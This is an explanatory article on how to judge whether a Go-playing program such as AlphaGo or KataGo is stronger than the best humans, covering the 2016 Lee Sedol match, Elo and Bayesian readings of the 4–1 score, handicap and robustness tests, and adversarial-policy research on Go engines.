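# How to tell whether a game-playing AI is beyond the best human players

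## The 2016 Go match and the question it left open

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one in a public match in Seoul. Computers had overtaken people at other games long before. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, lists chess, checkers, othello, backgammon and Scrabble. But a computer win over a Go professional had seemed at least ten years away.

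The match showed that a program could beat one of the best players in the world, but it was unclear how much better the program was. Many professionals who followed the games thought they were close, and Lee won the fourth. The 4–1 score is compatible with AlphaGo being slightly stronger than Lee, or being far stronger but having lost a game because of some defect in its play. The same difficulty can arise with any engine (a program that plays a game or evaluates positions in it) once it starts to beat the people who would otherwise judge its moves.

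### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black goes first. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its liberties. The opponent captures the whole chain by filling its last liberty. A group of stones that encloses two separate holes, which players call eyes, can't be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. A group that can neither make two eyes nor break out is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the fighting in Go is about which groups will live.

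The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, which applied in Seoul, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they surround, and the larger total wins, regardless of the margin. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points, called komi. In this match, komi was 7.5 points. If every point on the board ends up with one side or the other, Black needs 185 of the 361 to win and loses by half a point with 184.

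When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may put extra stones on the board before play begins. Players also use these handicap stones to measure differences in strength. A player is "two stones stronger" than another if a two-stone handicap makes their games even. Professionals hold ranks from 1 to 9 dan, and Lee was a 9 dan.

A finished game of Go is easy to count, but nobody can count one exactly in the middle of play, because the borders are still open. Players don't agree on how many points stones facing the empty centre are worth, and losing a single group of twenty stones swings the margin by forty points or more. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a later DeepMind paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on the successor program AlphaGo Zero, notes that human scoring rules give no well-defined score until the players have settled the boundaries.

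Every position has a true value in principle, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there. Computing it by brute force would require searching roughly $b^d$ sequences of moves, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position and $d$ is the length of the game. That is about $10^{123}$ sequences for chess ($b \approx 35$, $d \approx 80$) and about $10^{360}$ for Go ($b \approx 250$, $d \approx 150$). So a claim that White is ahead in the middle of a Go game is always an estimate, whether it comes from a professional or an engine.

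### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. One of these, the policy network, assigned a probability to every legal move in a given position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games played by strong players on an internet server. On positions outside the training set, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.

The value network takes a position and forecasts the winner as a single number. To train it, DeepMind first improved a copy of the policy network by having it play earlier versions of itself. The improved copy then played about 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the result, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

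Neither network looks ahead. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search does that, building up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position $s$ and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average of all evaluations found so far below that move, $P$ is the probability from the policy network, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. A move with a high $P$ that the search has barely tried gets a large bonus $u$. The bonus shrinks with every simulation through the move, so the choice eventually depends on $Q$.

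At the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the new position with the value network and also by playing the game out to the end at high speed, using a much cruder method to choose moves. It averages the two estimates and uses the result to update $Q$ for every move on the path. When its thinking time is over, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations went through. The number of positions an engine examines before it moves is its number of visits, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

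Under this formula, a move with a very small $P$ gets few simulations at first, so the search can miss, at least for a while, a strong reply that expert players rarely choose. A program of this design could therefore play most positions superbly and a few badly, but the formula alone isn't enough to work out how often that happens.

The $Q$ of the best move, put on a scale from 0 to 100%, is the engine's *win rate*:

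$$\text{win rate} = \frac{Q+1}{2}.$$

A $Q$ of −0.8 is thus a win rate of 10%, the level below which the 2015 version of AlphaGo resigned. This win rate is the engine's estimate of the chance that a side wins if both sides continue at the engine's own level. It assumes neither perfect play nor the actual opponent. When AlphaGo showed 80% in a game with Lee, the 80% was a forecast for AlphaGo playing the rest of the game against itself. People often also use "win rate" for the share of games a player wins in a match, which is a different quantity.

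A win rate also doesn't measure the size of a lead. DeepMind trained the value network only on wins and losses, so a near-certain win by half a point gets a higher number than a probable win by thirty points, and the program chooses its moves accordingly.

The version that played in Seoul differed somewhat from the published one. According to Silver and colleagues in the AlphaGo Zero paper, its networks were larger and had trained for longer, and its value network had learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. The earlier value network had learned from games played by the policy network without search. The policy network alone is a weaker player than the complete program, so the change brought the win rate closer to an actual probability of winning.

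### Five games in Seoul

Before the match, the main public evidence of AlphaGo's strength against people was a 5–0 win in October 2015 over Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional. Fan also played five informal games at faster time limits that week and won two. Lee ranked far above Fan. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) recalled that he expected "an easy victory" when the invitation came.

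The games were even, without handicap, and each player had two hours plus short overtime periods.

| Game | Date in March 2016 | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | Black | Lee | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

AlphaGo had won the match after three games. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), described the first game as neck-and-neck throughout in his running account, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. In game 4, AlphaGo was doing well for the first half. Then Lee found a move that commentators called brilliant, AlphaGo responded with a mistake, and the game turned in Lee's favor. Game 5 was close until the very end, and AlphaGo again made what looked like an error, this time early in the game. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who commentated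 in English, found it hard to tell when AlphaGo was ahead or behind.

All five games ended with a resignation. Nobody ever counted a final score, so the results contain no margins of victory, only who won.

### Yudkowsky's reading, before and after game 4

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the question in a Facebook post that he wrote after game 2 and published as AlphaGo was winning game 3. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, republished the post on 15 March with notes that Yudkowsky had added after game 4.

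Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected that Lee was "far outclassed" in games that only looked balanced. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored its lead in points. Slightly imperfect moves might therefore have reduced Lee's chances while the board still looked even to humans, including the professionals who thought Lee was ahead early in a game. Yudkowsky wrote that, for all anyone could tell, AlphaGo might have won even if Lee had been given a one-stone handicap.

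He argued from this that if an observer, even a professional, thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the observer should conclude that they misjudged X or Y, not that AlphaGo erred.

He also argued, independently of the games, that the best humans span a narrow part of the range of possible skill, and that a fast-improving program passes through it quickly. DeepMind had picked the date in advance, so it would have been a coincidence for the program to be just level with Lee that day. Before the outcome of game 1 was clear, Yudkowsky had said that a 3–2 result for either side would surprise him most.

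This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the match date being unrelated to the program's strength, and DeepMind could measure its own progress. A company that issues its challenge as soon as it expects to win will get closer matches than one that picks a date without knowing how strong its program is. The argument gives some reason to doubt that the two players were exactly equal, but little reason to believe the gap was huge.

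After AlphaGo lost game 4, Yudkowsky put a note at the head of the post saying that the loss had "at least partially invalidated" it. The loss most obviously undermined his rule about X and Y, since critics of an engine that makes plain mistakes are sometimes right. He wrote that the "Kasparov Window" might be wider than he had thought. By this he meant the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. He also allowed that the even-looking games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of hidden strength.

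He wrote that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs" rather than only slightly better than Lee. By this he meant that most of its odd-looking moves were too good for humans to understand, and a few were actually bad. He thought chess engines had passed that stage years earlier.

A simpler explanation of game 4 is that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, and somewhat better players lose one game in five. "Superhuman with bugs" looks suspect by comparison, because someone who believes it can attribute every win to strength and every loss to a bug. That explanation is justified only if it predicts something that a small advantage over Lee would not.

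Yudkowsky's test was to have several superhuman engines analyse the games. In both the original text and the notes, he expected such engines to exist within a few years and make the matter clear. A stronger version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero later beat the exact program that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, under the time limits used in Seoul. The second result shows how much room there was above the 2016 program but not where that program stood relative to Lee, because an engine can lose every game to a much stronger successor whether it is slightly better than the best humans or far better. Finding that out requires using the stronger engines to examine the moves.

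### Three hypotheses

*Near-human strength* is the hypothesis that a program plays at about the level of the best humans, a little above or a little below. If this was true of AlphaGo, the games that looked close really were close, and its loss in game 4 was an ordinary defeat.

*Superhuman with bugs* is the hypothesis that a program is far stronger than any human in most positions but badly wrong in a few. If this was true of AlphaGo, the games that looked close may not have been, and Lee won game 4 because he reached one of the few positions that AlphaGo got badly wrong.

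A program may also be *superhuman without faults that a human can use*. Such a program may still make mistakes, as long as no human can find them and steer a game into them. Lee's win in Game 4 is evidence against this hypothesis for the 2016 version of AlphaGo, although one win does not show that he could have repeated it.

A program can play far better than the best humans in normal games and still have weaknesses that a human can exploit. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reported a simple strategy that people can understand and that consistently beat superhuman Go programs.

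So judging AlphaGo, or any engine in its position, requires evidence on both points. Five results and the puzzlement of professional players are weak evidence on either. What observation, from the games already played or from new ones, would be likely if the program were a little better than Lee but unlikely if it were far better with a few bad faults?

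## Say what "beyond top human players" means before testing it

People who argued about AlphaGo's strength in March 2016 often used the same words to make different claims. The 4–1 score is about who wins. Yudkowsky's guess that AlphaGo might have won even after giving Lee a stone is about how much stronger AlphaGo was, and his "Kasparov Window" is about whether a human can learn to beat the program. An engine can be beyond the best humans in one of these senses but not in another.

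### Four standards

A program meets the *match standard* if it wins most of its games against the best humans under match rules. "Most" needs a number, because the best humans can still often beat a program that wins 55% of its games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go engine. They defined "strongly superhuman" as winning at least 90% of games against the strongest living player.

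An AI meets the *error standard* if it loses less per move through mistakes than the best humans do. The usual measure is *point loss*, which is how far a move lowers the player's expected score compared with the best move found by the *reference engine*, the program used to judge the moves. The reference engine should be stronger than both players. No such engine was publicly available in March 2016.

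The *handicap standard* requires the program to keep winning after giving the human a head start, which in Go usually means extra stones. The *robustness standard* requires the program to keep winning against opponents who have studied it and are looking for its faults.

A short example shows how a program can meet the match standard and fail the error standard. Suppose it plays five games against top professionals, all counted to the end, with a komi that makes the starting position exactly even. It wins four games by 3 points each and loses the fifth by 40, after misjudging a large group. If the reference engine is perfect, every point of the final margin comes from somebody's point loss:

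$$\text{program's margin} = \text{opponent's total point loss} - \text{program's total point loss}.$$

The program's margins add up to 12 − 40 = −28. It won 80% of the games, but it gave away 28 more points than its opponents did, or about 0.05 points per move if each side made 120 moves a game. If a single move in the fifth game cost 43 points, then the program gave away 15 fewer points than its opponents on the rest of its moves. So we have to specify whether a claim about errors concerns the average move, the typical move or the worst one.

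KataGo's July 2026 match against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, shows the difference between the match standard and the handicap standard. Shin received two stones, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, and won two games to one. He had said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reported. If he is right, KataGo easily meets the match standard, though it fell short of the handicap standard at two stones in this series. Three games are too few to establish whether it meets the handicap standard, and Shin would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

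KataGo also fails the robustness standard, since Wang and colleagues trained a program that beats it almost every time but loses to amateurs. Chess had a milder case in 2002, when the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz. He won games 2 and 3 by exploiting a weakness not visible in the final score, playing conservatively for long-term advantages beyond the program's search.

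### The conditions of a claim

"KataGo is superhuman" is too vague to test, because the same network plays at very different levels depending on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimated one KataGo network's strength at different amounts of search, using the Elo scale of a public rating list of professionals. The top human on that list was then rated 3,845. A 400-point gap gives the higher-rated player ten-to-one odds of winning. The amount of search is measured in playouts, each of which is one simulation and roughly equivalent to one visit.

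| Search per move | Estimated rating | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 playouts | 3,063 | Among the world's top 500 |
| 512 playouts | 4,500 | 655 points above the top-ranked player |

They estimate that the network is superhuman beyond 128 playouts. They derived the ratings through a chain of other engines, starting with ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the world's best player, but acknowledge that 20 wins don't fully justify this. If the assumption is wrong, all three ratings shift by the same amount, so the gap of 1,762 points between no search and 512 playouts would remain. That gap comes from games between engines, though, and might be smaller against people.

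The claim should include the hardware because it limits how many visits fit into the available time. A visit count alone doesn't determine strength, because spreading the same number of visits over more parallel threads tends to weaken KataGo, as Wang and colleagues note.

Both sides' time limits affect the result. AlphaGo did worse against Fan Hui in their faster games than in their formal ones. In 2026, Shin had five hours per game plus 30-second overtime periods, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. It could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, so the short limit hardly made it a weak opponent. But the result is little evidence of how Shin would do with one hour, or against a KataGo with ten minutes a move.

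"The best humans" also needs a date. Professionals have trained with engines since AlphaGo, and Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional who commentated on Shin's match, said that even three stones would have been difficult without the past ten years of learning. If his impression is correct, a program level with the best players of 2016 would be weaker than the best players of 2026.

A claim should also state whether the humans may study the program or play it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues point out that people on Go servers can play a bot many times and adjust, while the bot stays the same. A rating from such games partly measures how well the bot plays against people who have studied it. Shin spent months studying KataGo before their match, while Lee had only five games against the version of AlphaGo he faced in Seoul.

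Finally, anyone making the claim has to specify which version of the program it covers and whether that version stays unchanged during the test. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost 3½–2½ to an upgraded Deep Blue in May 1997, so the two matches tested different versions. If a developer repairs the program between games, even a single match tests more than one version.

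With these conditions in place, a testable claim might read: "This KataGo network, frozen and running at 10,000 visits a move on a specified graphics card, wins at least 90% of even games against each of the ten top-ranked players of 2026, who have five hours per game and have had six months to practise against it." A program that passes this test could still fail if the players had two years to practise.

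### Two programs that both win 79%

The match standard is the easiest to apply, but it can't distinguish a program of near-human strength from a superhuman program with bugs. For example, two imaginary programs might each play many even games against the best humans.

Program A is moderately better than its opponents in all kinds of positions and wins 79% of its games. Program B is much better and wins 99% of ordinary games. But in 20% of its games a position arises that it misjudges so badly that it always loses. Its overall share of wins is

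$$0.8 \times 0.99 = 0.792.$$

Both records imply an Elo gap of about 230 points over the human opponents. If the games are independent, each program has about a 41% chance of winning a five-game match 4–1. But in games where the fault doesn't appear, Program B's gap is about 800 points.

More generally, let $f$ be the share of games in which a fatal fault appears and $w$ the share that the program wins otherwise. Its overall share of wins is then

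$$p = (1-f)\,w.$$

If $p$ is 0.79, $f$ can be anything from 0, with $w = 0.79$, to 0.21, with $w = 1$. A longer match gives a more precise estimate of $p$ but doesn't determine $f$ or $w$. To separate them, an observer has to examine the play within games or change the conditions.

One way is to let the humans study the programs. If they learn to trigger Program B's fault in 60% of games, it wins only 0.4 × 0.99, or about 40%, of its games and loses most of them. Players who study Program A may win a few extra games by knowing its habits, but no single kind of position beats it.

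A handicap distinguishes the programs without any study. If a handicap is worth 230 Elo points against either program and doesn't change how often the fault appears, Program A's win rate drops from 79% to 50%. Program B's only drops from 79% to 77%, because it still wins about 96% of its ordinary games. In practice, extra stones lead to unusual positions, which could make the fault more or less common. But the predicted win rates differ enough that a modest number of games could tell the programs apart.

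Program C has a fault that never arises by accident. It wins 99% of its games and looks flawless until somebody finds the fault. KataGo was close to this case. Professionals and amateurs had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its faults before they did. Ordinary games can show that Program C is much stronger than Program A, but not whether it has a fault that a human could exploit.

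### What each hypothesis predicts

During the match in Seoul, one spectator posted rival hypotheses and their predictions on LessWrong, an online forum whose users have a strong interest in AI. The spectator didn't play Go, but had seen commentary suggesting that game 1 was close until the end. One hypothesis was that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, and so exploited a kind of close game that humans handle badly. In that case, AlphaGo would win every game narrowly. The alternative was that AlphaGo and Lee were evenly matched, in which case each would win some games.

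The spectator later added that evidence was accumulating for the first hypothesis. After the match, the spectator said the final results suggested "something between the two".

Writing the predictions down early made it possible to see that neither had come true. But both were mostly about the score, and the part about narrow wins couldn't be checked because every game ended in resignation. The predictions also didn't allow for a program that was far stronger than Lee but had a serious fault, which could produce the same 4–1 score.

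The spectator added that an even match might mean Go "saturates", with the best humans already so near the limit of useful skill that no program can be far beyond them. Someone replied that this had not happened in backgammon, chess or checkers. AlphaGo Zero's results later showed that it was not true of Go either.

A more useful set of predictions covers what happens inside the games and what changes under new conditions:

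| Evidence | Near-human strength | Superhuman with bugs | Superhuman without faults that a human can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of errors | Similar to the best humans' errors | Smaller than the best humans' on most moves, but enormous on a few | Smaller than the best humans', with no enormous ones in games against people |
| Form of the losses | A gradual decline, or a mistake that a top human might also make | A sudden collapse from a good position, while the program's own win rate is still high | Very few losses, with no common cause |
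| Results once humans have studied the program | A small change | Humans win much more often, by reaching the same kind of position | Almost no change |
| Handicap results | The share of wins drops quickly, to half or less within a stone or two | The share of wins drops slowly, and the same sudden losses recur | The program wins nearly every game until the handicap approaches its real advantage |
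| Effect of repairing one fault | Little change | A large gain if that fault caused most of the losses | Little or no change against humans |

No single row is decisive. Top humans sometimes make enormous errors too, so one collapse is also consistent with near-human strength. A strong case for a bug requires several losses with the same cause.

AlphaGo's loss in game 4 is roughly what we would expect from an AI that is superhuman with bugs. Engadget's *Google AI finally loses to Go world champion* (2016) reported Hassabis's statement that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79 but that its evaluation did not reflect the damage until move 87. AlphaGo made three more moves in between. This is only mild evidence, because a strong human can also take several moves to see that a fight has gone wrong. KataGo's losses to Wang and colleagues' program are much clearer examples. KataGo typically estimated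 its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost a huge group.

The effect of fixing a weakness is hard to measure. Hassabis told reporters that AlphaGo's game 4 loss would help his team find weaknesses to fix, according to Fortune's *korean player beats alphago* (2016). The ideal test would have been to fix only the weakness exposed in that game, then play the same humans again. AlphaGo Master's later wins don't isolate the effect of a single fix, because Master was a stronger program overall.

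Wang and colleagues came close to a controlled repair. They added a rule to KataGo that blocked the first fault they found, and the repaired version won all 1,000 games against the program that had exploited that fault. It won 461 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired KataGo at 2,048 visits a move, so its ordinary strength had barely changed. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired version and found a different fault. If a repair doesn't improve a program's results in ordinary games, that is only weak evidence against "superhuman with bugs", because the fault may never have come up in those games. Even a large improvement would not show that the program has no other faults.

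## Read the match score

If AlphaGo and Lee had played thousands of games under the conditions of March 2016, AlphaGo would have won some share $p$ of them. The five games in Seoul are a small sample from which to estimate $p$. Elo ratings express the same quantity as a difference in strength:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}, \qquad D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

$D$ is the Elo gap between the players. A gap of 0 means each player wins half the games, 200 points means the stronger player wins 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or ten to one. In chess, a draw counts as half a win. In Go, a komi of 7.5 points rules out draws.

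### What 4–1 implies

If the games are independent and AlphaGo has the same chance in each, the probability of a 4–1 score is

$$5\,p^4(1-p).$$

The factor 5 is there because the single loss could come in any of the five games. The expression is largest at $p = 0.8$, so 80% is the best estimate. That gives a gap of $400 \log_{10} 4$, or about 241 points, in AlphaGo's favour.

A 4–1 score is consistent with a wide range of values for $p$, AlphaGo's chance of winning a game. The exact 95% interval runs from 28%, where the chance of four or more wins in five games is 2.5%, to 99.5%, where the chance of four or fewer is 2.5%. These limits correspond to Elo gaps of about −160 and +920. The score therefore fits a match in which Lee was clearly the better player and had a bad week, as well as one in which AlphaGo would lose only one game in 200 and Lee happened to get that game.

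An equal player would also win at least 4 out of 5 games fairly often. Five games between equals have 32 equally likely outcomes. AlphaGo loses exactly once in five of those outcomes and never in one, so the probability is 6/32, or 18.75%.

That figure is easily mistaken for the probability that AlphaGo was no better than Lee. It is the probability of the score given equal strength, and turning it around requires a *prior*, which is a statement of how likely each value of $p$ seemed before the match. The simplest prior treats all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a 4–1 score, the probability that AlphaGo was the weaker side is then

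$$\int_0^{0.5} 30\,p^4(1-p)\,dp = \frac{7}{64} \approx 11\%,$$

where the 30 makes the probabilities over the whole range add up to one.

A longer match would have narrowed the range of plausible win rates, but slowly. If AlphaGo had won 40 games out of 50, the best estimate of its win rate would still be 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%, or about +117 to +381 points. That would settle who was stronger but not by how much, since 117 points is a modest advantage and 381 is a very large one.

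### Was a close match likely to begin with?

Yudkowsky had argued that a fast-improving program passes quickly through the level of the best humans, so a close match would be unlikely from the start. He estimated that programs and the best Go players were about equal during "a week in late January".

We can estimate the size of this effect from AlphaGo's ratings. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the version that beat Fan Hui in October 2015 at 3,144 and the version that beat Lee in March 2016 at 3,739. The program gained 595 points in five months, or about 120 a month. Suppose a match is close when the players are within 200 points of each other, so that the weaker one wins at least 24% of the games. At that rate, the program takes between three and four months to gain the 400 points that separate being 200 below its opponent from being 200 above. In one week it gains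 less than 30 points, which is too small a difference to detect in five games.

If the match date had been picked at random from a two-year period that included the crossing, the match would have fallen in the close zone about one time in seven. DeepMind did not pick the date at random, but it could not have timed the match exactly either. The press had reported the March match by 27 January, and Google DeepMind (2016) announced the dates of 9 to 15 March on 22 February. At its average rate, the program would have gained about 160 points over the six weeks from late January. So Yudkowsky was right that a close match was less likely than most people assumed, but a close match would not have been a great coincidence.

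Chess programs crossed the human range far more slowly. AI Impacts, a research project that collects data on the history of AI progress, put the first complete chess program at about 800 Elo in 1957, the level of a human beginner. According to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top machine rating first passed the top human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and Garry Kasparov stood at 2,851. At that average rate of 43 points a year, a program needs more than nine years to cross the close zone. AI Impacts acknowledges that the 1957 figure is shaky. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts instead from a program rated 1,631 in 1984 and has programs passing the best humans by 2005, which implies about 58 points a year and about seven years in the zone.

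Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov fell inside that long period. AI Impacts points out that the match does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written midway through the AlphaGo match, reports its author's finding that Kasparov played 200 points below his usual form against Deep Blue. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win corresponds to a rating gap of about 58 points. If both figures are right, Deep Blue was about 140 points weaker than Kasparov at his usual level.

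Go programs also took a long time to get from beginner to champion. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that it took more than 30 years, ending in 2017. So the history of games doesn't support a general rule that programs pass quickly through the human range. For the match in Seoul, though, AlphaGo's own recent rate of improvement matters more than the average rate for chess programs, and it was more than 20 times as high.

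### How the prior changes the reading of 4–1

People with different priors can accept the same score and the same arithmetic and still disagree about AlphaGo. Here are three priors, none of which favours either player at the start:

| Prior | Median Elo gap after 4–1 | Chance that AlphaGo was weaker | Chance that the gap exceeded 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the players are probably within 160 points of each other | +43 | 27% | Practically zero |
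| Every share of wins from 0 to 100% is equally likely | +178 | 11% | 10% |
| Wide: every Elo gap from −1,000 to +1,000 is equally likely | +286 | 6% | 31% |

Someone who started with the middle row and then saw the players split 18 games 9–9 would hold the narrow prior, and five more games would barely change their estimate. The middle row puts half of its probability on gaps of less than 191 points, so it isn't neutral, even though it looks that way. Someone who takes Yudkowsky's argument seriously should hold a prior closer to the wide one.

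Even with the wide prior, the 4–1 score is poor evidence of a huge gap. The chance that AlphaGo is more than 400 points stronger rises only from 30% before the match to 31% after it. The score almost rules out Lee being far stronger, and most of that probability moves to gaps between −200 and +400. The chance that the players were within 200 points of each other rises from 20% to 33%.

When AlphaGo led 3–0, the wide prior gave a 75% chance of a gap above 400 points, so Yudkowsky's belief that Lee was far outclassed was reasonable when he published it. The loss in game 4 lowered that chance, which was 31% after AlphaGo won game 5.

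This calculation describes AlphaGo's strength with a single number, which doesn't suit a program that is superhuman with bugs. A program that is 800 points stronger in all positions has only about a 5% chance of winning 4–1, but that score is quite likely for one like Program B, whose fault arises in a fifth of its games. The loss is therefore evidence against a large, uniform advantage, but not against a large advantage with a bad fault.

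### What people predicted

Lee predicted in February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. On 8 March, the day before the first game, he said this score might not happen and that he "should be a little nervous" (*Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo*, The Korea Times, 2016). By then DeepMind had explained the program's algorithm to him. He still expected to win the match (*Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, Korea JoongAng Daily), but he was less sure about a match a year later (Youkyung Lee, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, Associated Press, 2016).

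Lee's February forecast would have been about right for the October version of the program, which had beaten Fan Hui. If the March version was 241 points stronger than Lee and 595 points stronger than the October version, then Lee was about 354 points stronger than the October version. He would have won 88% of games against it, and at least four games in about 90% of five-game matches. On these figures, Lee's mistake was to underestimate how much the program would improve in five months.

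Other experts were divided. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions in January 2016. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program solved checkers, said he would bet on the human, though he thought AlphaGo could reach the top "within a year or two". He compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy, and recalled that Deep Blue had regularly beaten grandmasters from 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had not bet on the program. He said the team would be very disappointed to lose, but that humans had tricks the program couldn't train against.

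A forecaster may give each player a 50% chance of winning the match because they think the players are about equal (a narrow prior) or because they have no idea which one is far stronger (a wide prior). Hajin Lee's 50% suggests a wide prior, because she introduced it with "I don't know" and had been amazed by what she had heard about the program. Forecasters who want others to learn from the result should give a probability for each score. Someone who thinks the players are equal should give 5–0 sweeps, in either direction, a combined probability of about 6%, while someone with the wide prior should give them about 64%.

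After losing the match 4–1, Lee maintained that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). The score is consistent with his claim.

### The results that followed

DeepMind continued to improve AlphaGo and tested the new versions against people and against older versions.

| Date | Winner | Opponent | Score | Conditions |
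|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Top professionals | 60–0 | Online games, played over seven days |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, world number one | 3–0 | Formal match in Wuzhen, China |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee | 100–0 | Time limits and komi as in Seoul |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, larger version, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | Time limits and komi as in Seoul |

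Master's 60 wins are the strongest evidence about humans. When a player wins every game, the best estimate of $p$ is 100%, which is useless as an Elo gap because it is infinite. A lower bound is more informative. If Master's chance in each game was $p$, the chance of 60 wins in a row was $p^{60}$, and that drops to 5% when

$$p = 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.951.$$

So we can be 95% confident that Master would win at least about 95% of such games, which means a rating gap of at least 516 points. The professionals weren't all equally strong, but the bound still holds for Master's average chance against them if the games were independent. The same bound means that a fault that loses Master the game whenever it appears could appear in at most about 5% of such games.

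Both bounds apply only to those conditions. Sixty games in seven days is more than eight a day, so these games were much faster than the ones in Seoul. Fast games probably hurt humans more than the AI. The professionals also had little time to study their opponent.

The match against Ke Jie removed the time pressure but lasted only three games. AlphaGo won all three, which an equal player would do one time in eight. The same method gives a lower bound of 37% on its win rate, or a rating difference of −94 points. Ke had prepared by studying Master's online games, and he opened game 1 with moves that AlphaGo often played, but lost by half a point. According to DeepMind's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017), AlphaGo was running on a single machine with a tenth of the computing power it had used against Lee.

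AlphaGo Zero's results include no games against humans. It beat the 2016 version of AlphaGo 100–0, which gives a lower bound of 97% on its win rate, or a lead of at least about 607 Elo points. It did so using 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the 2016 version used 48. This is overwhelming evidence that Zero was the stronger program, but applying it to human players requires assuming that a gap between two programs carries over to a gap between a program and a person.

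In a tournament with five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues rated Master at 4,858, which is 1,119 points above the 2016 version. If the 2016 version was 241 points above Lee, adding the gaps puts Master 1,360 points above him, and he would win about one game in 2,500. Master's games against professionals support 516 points of that gap, and the other 844 depend on games between programs.

### Why ratings among programs can overstate the gap to humans

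Silver and colleagues included the results of the matches against Fan and Lee when they computed their ratings, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Those two short matches are the only link between the rating scale and human players.

One source of the bias is the similarity between versions of AlphaGo, which learned from related games and tend to consider the same moves. If a new version evaluates the same positions slightly better, it may win a very large share of games against the old one, because it finds most of what the old version finds and a little more. A human opponent plays differently and leads the game into other positions, where the improvement may matter less. The Elo formula doesn't account for this difference, because it converts a share of wins into points the same way for every opponent.

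Results between players also need not be transitive. A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. Suppose a new version of a program is exactly as strong as the old one against humans but has learned to trigger the old version's worst fault in 90% of their games. It wins those games and half of the rest, for a total of 95%. It therefore gains 511 points on a rating list, even though it is no stronger against humans.

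Go players considered this possibility at the time. In *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger*, a discussion on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one participant suggested that a new version might be reliably exploiting the weakness Lee had found in game 4, but thought it could equally well be much stronger in general. Wang and colleagues later showed how far transitivity can fail by building an opponent that beat KataGo but that amateurs can beat.

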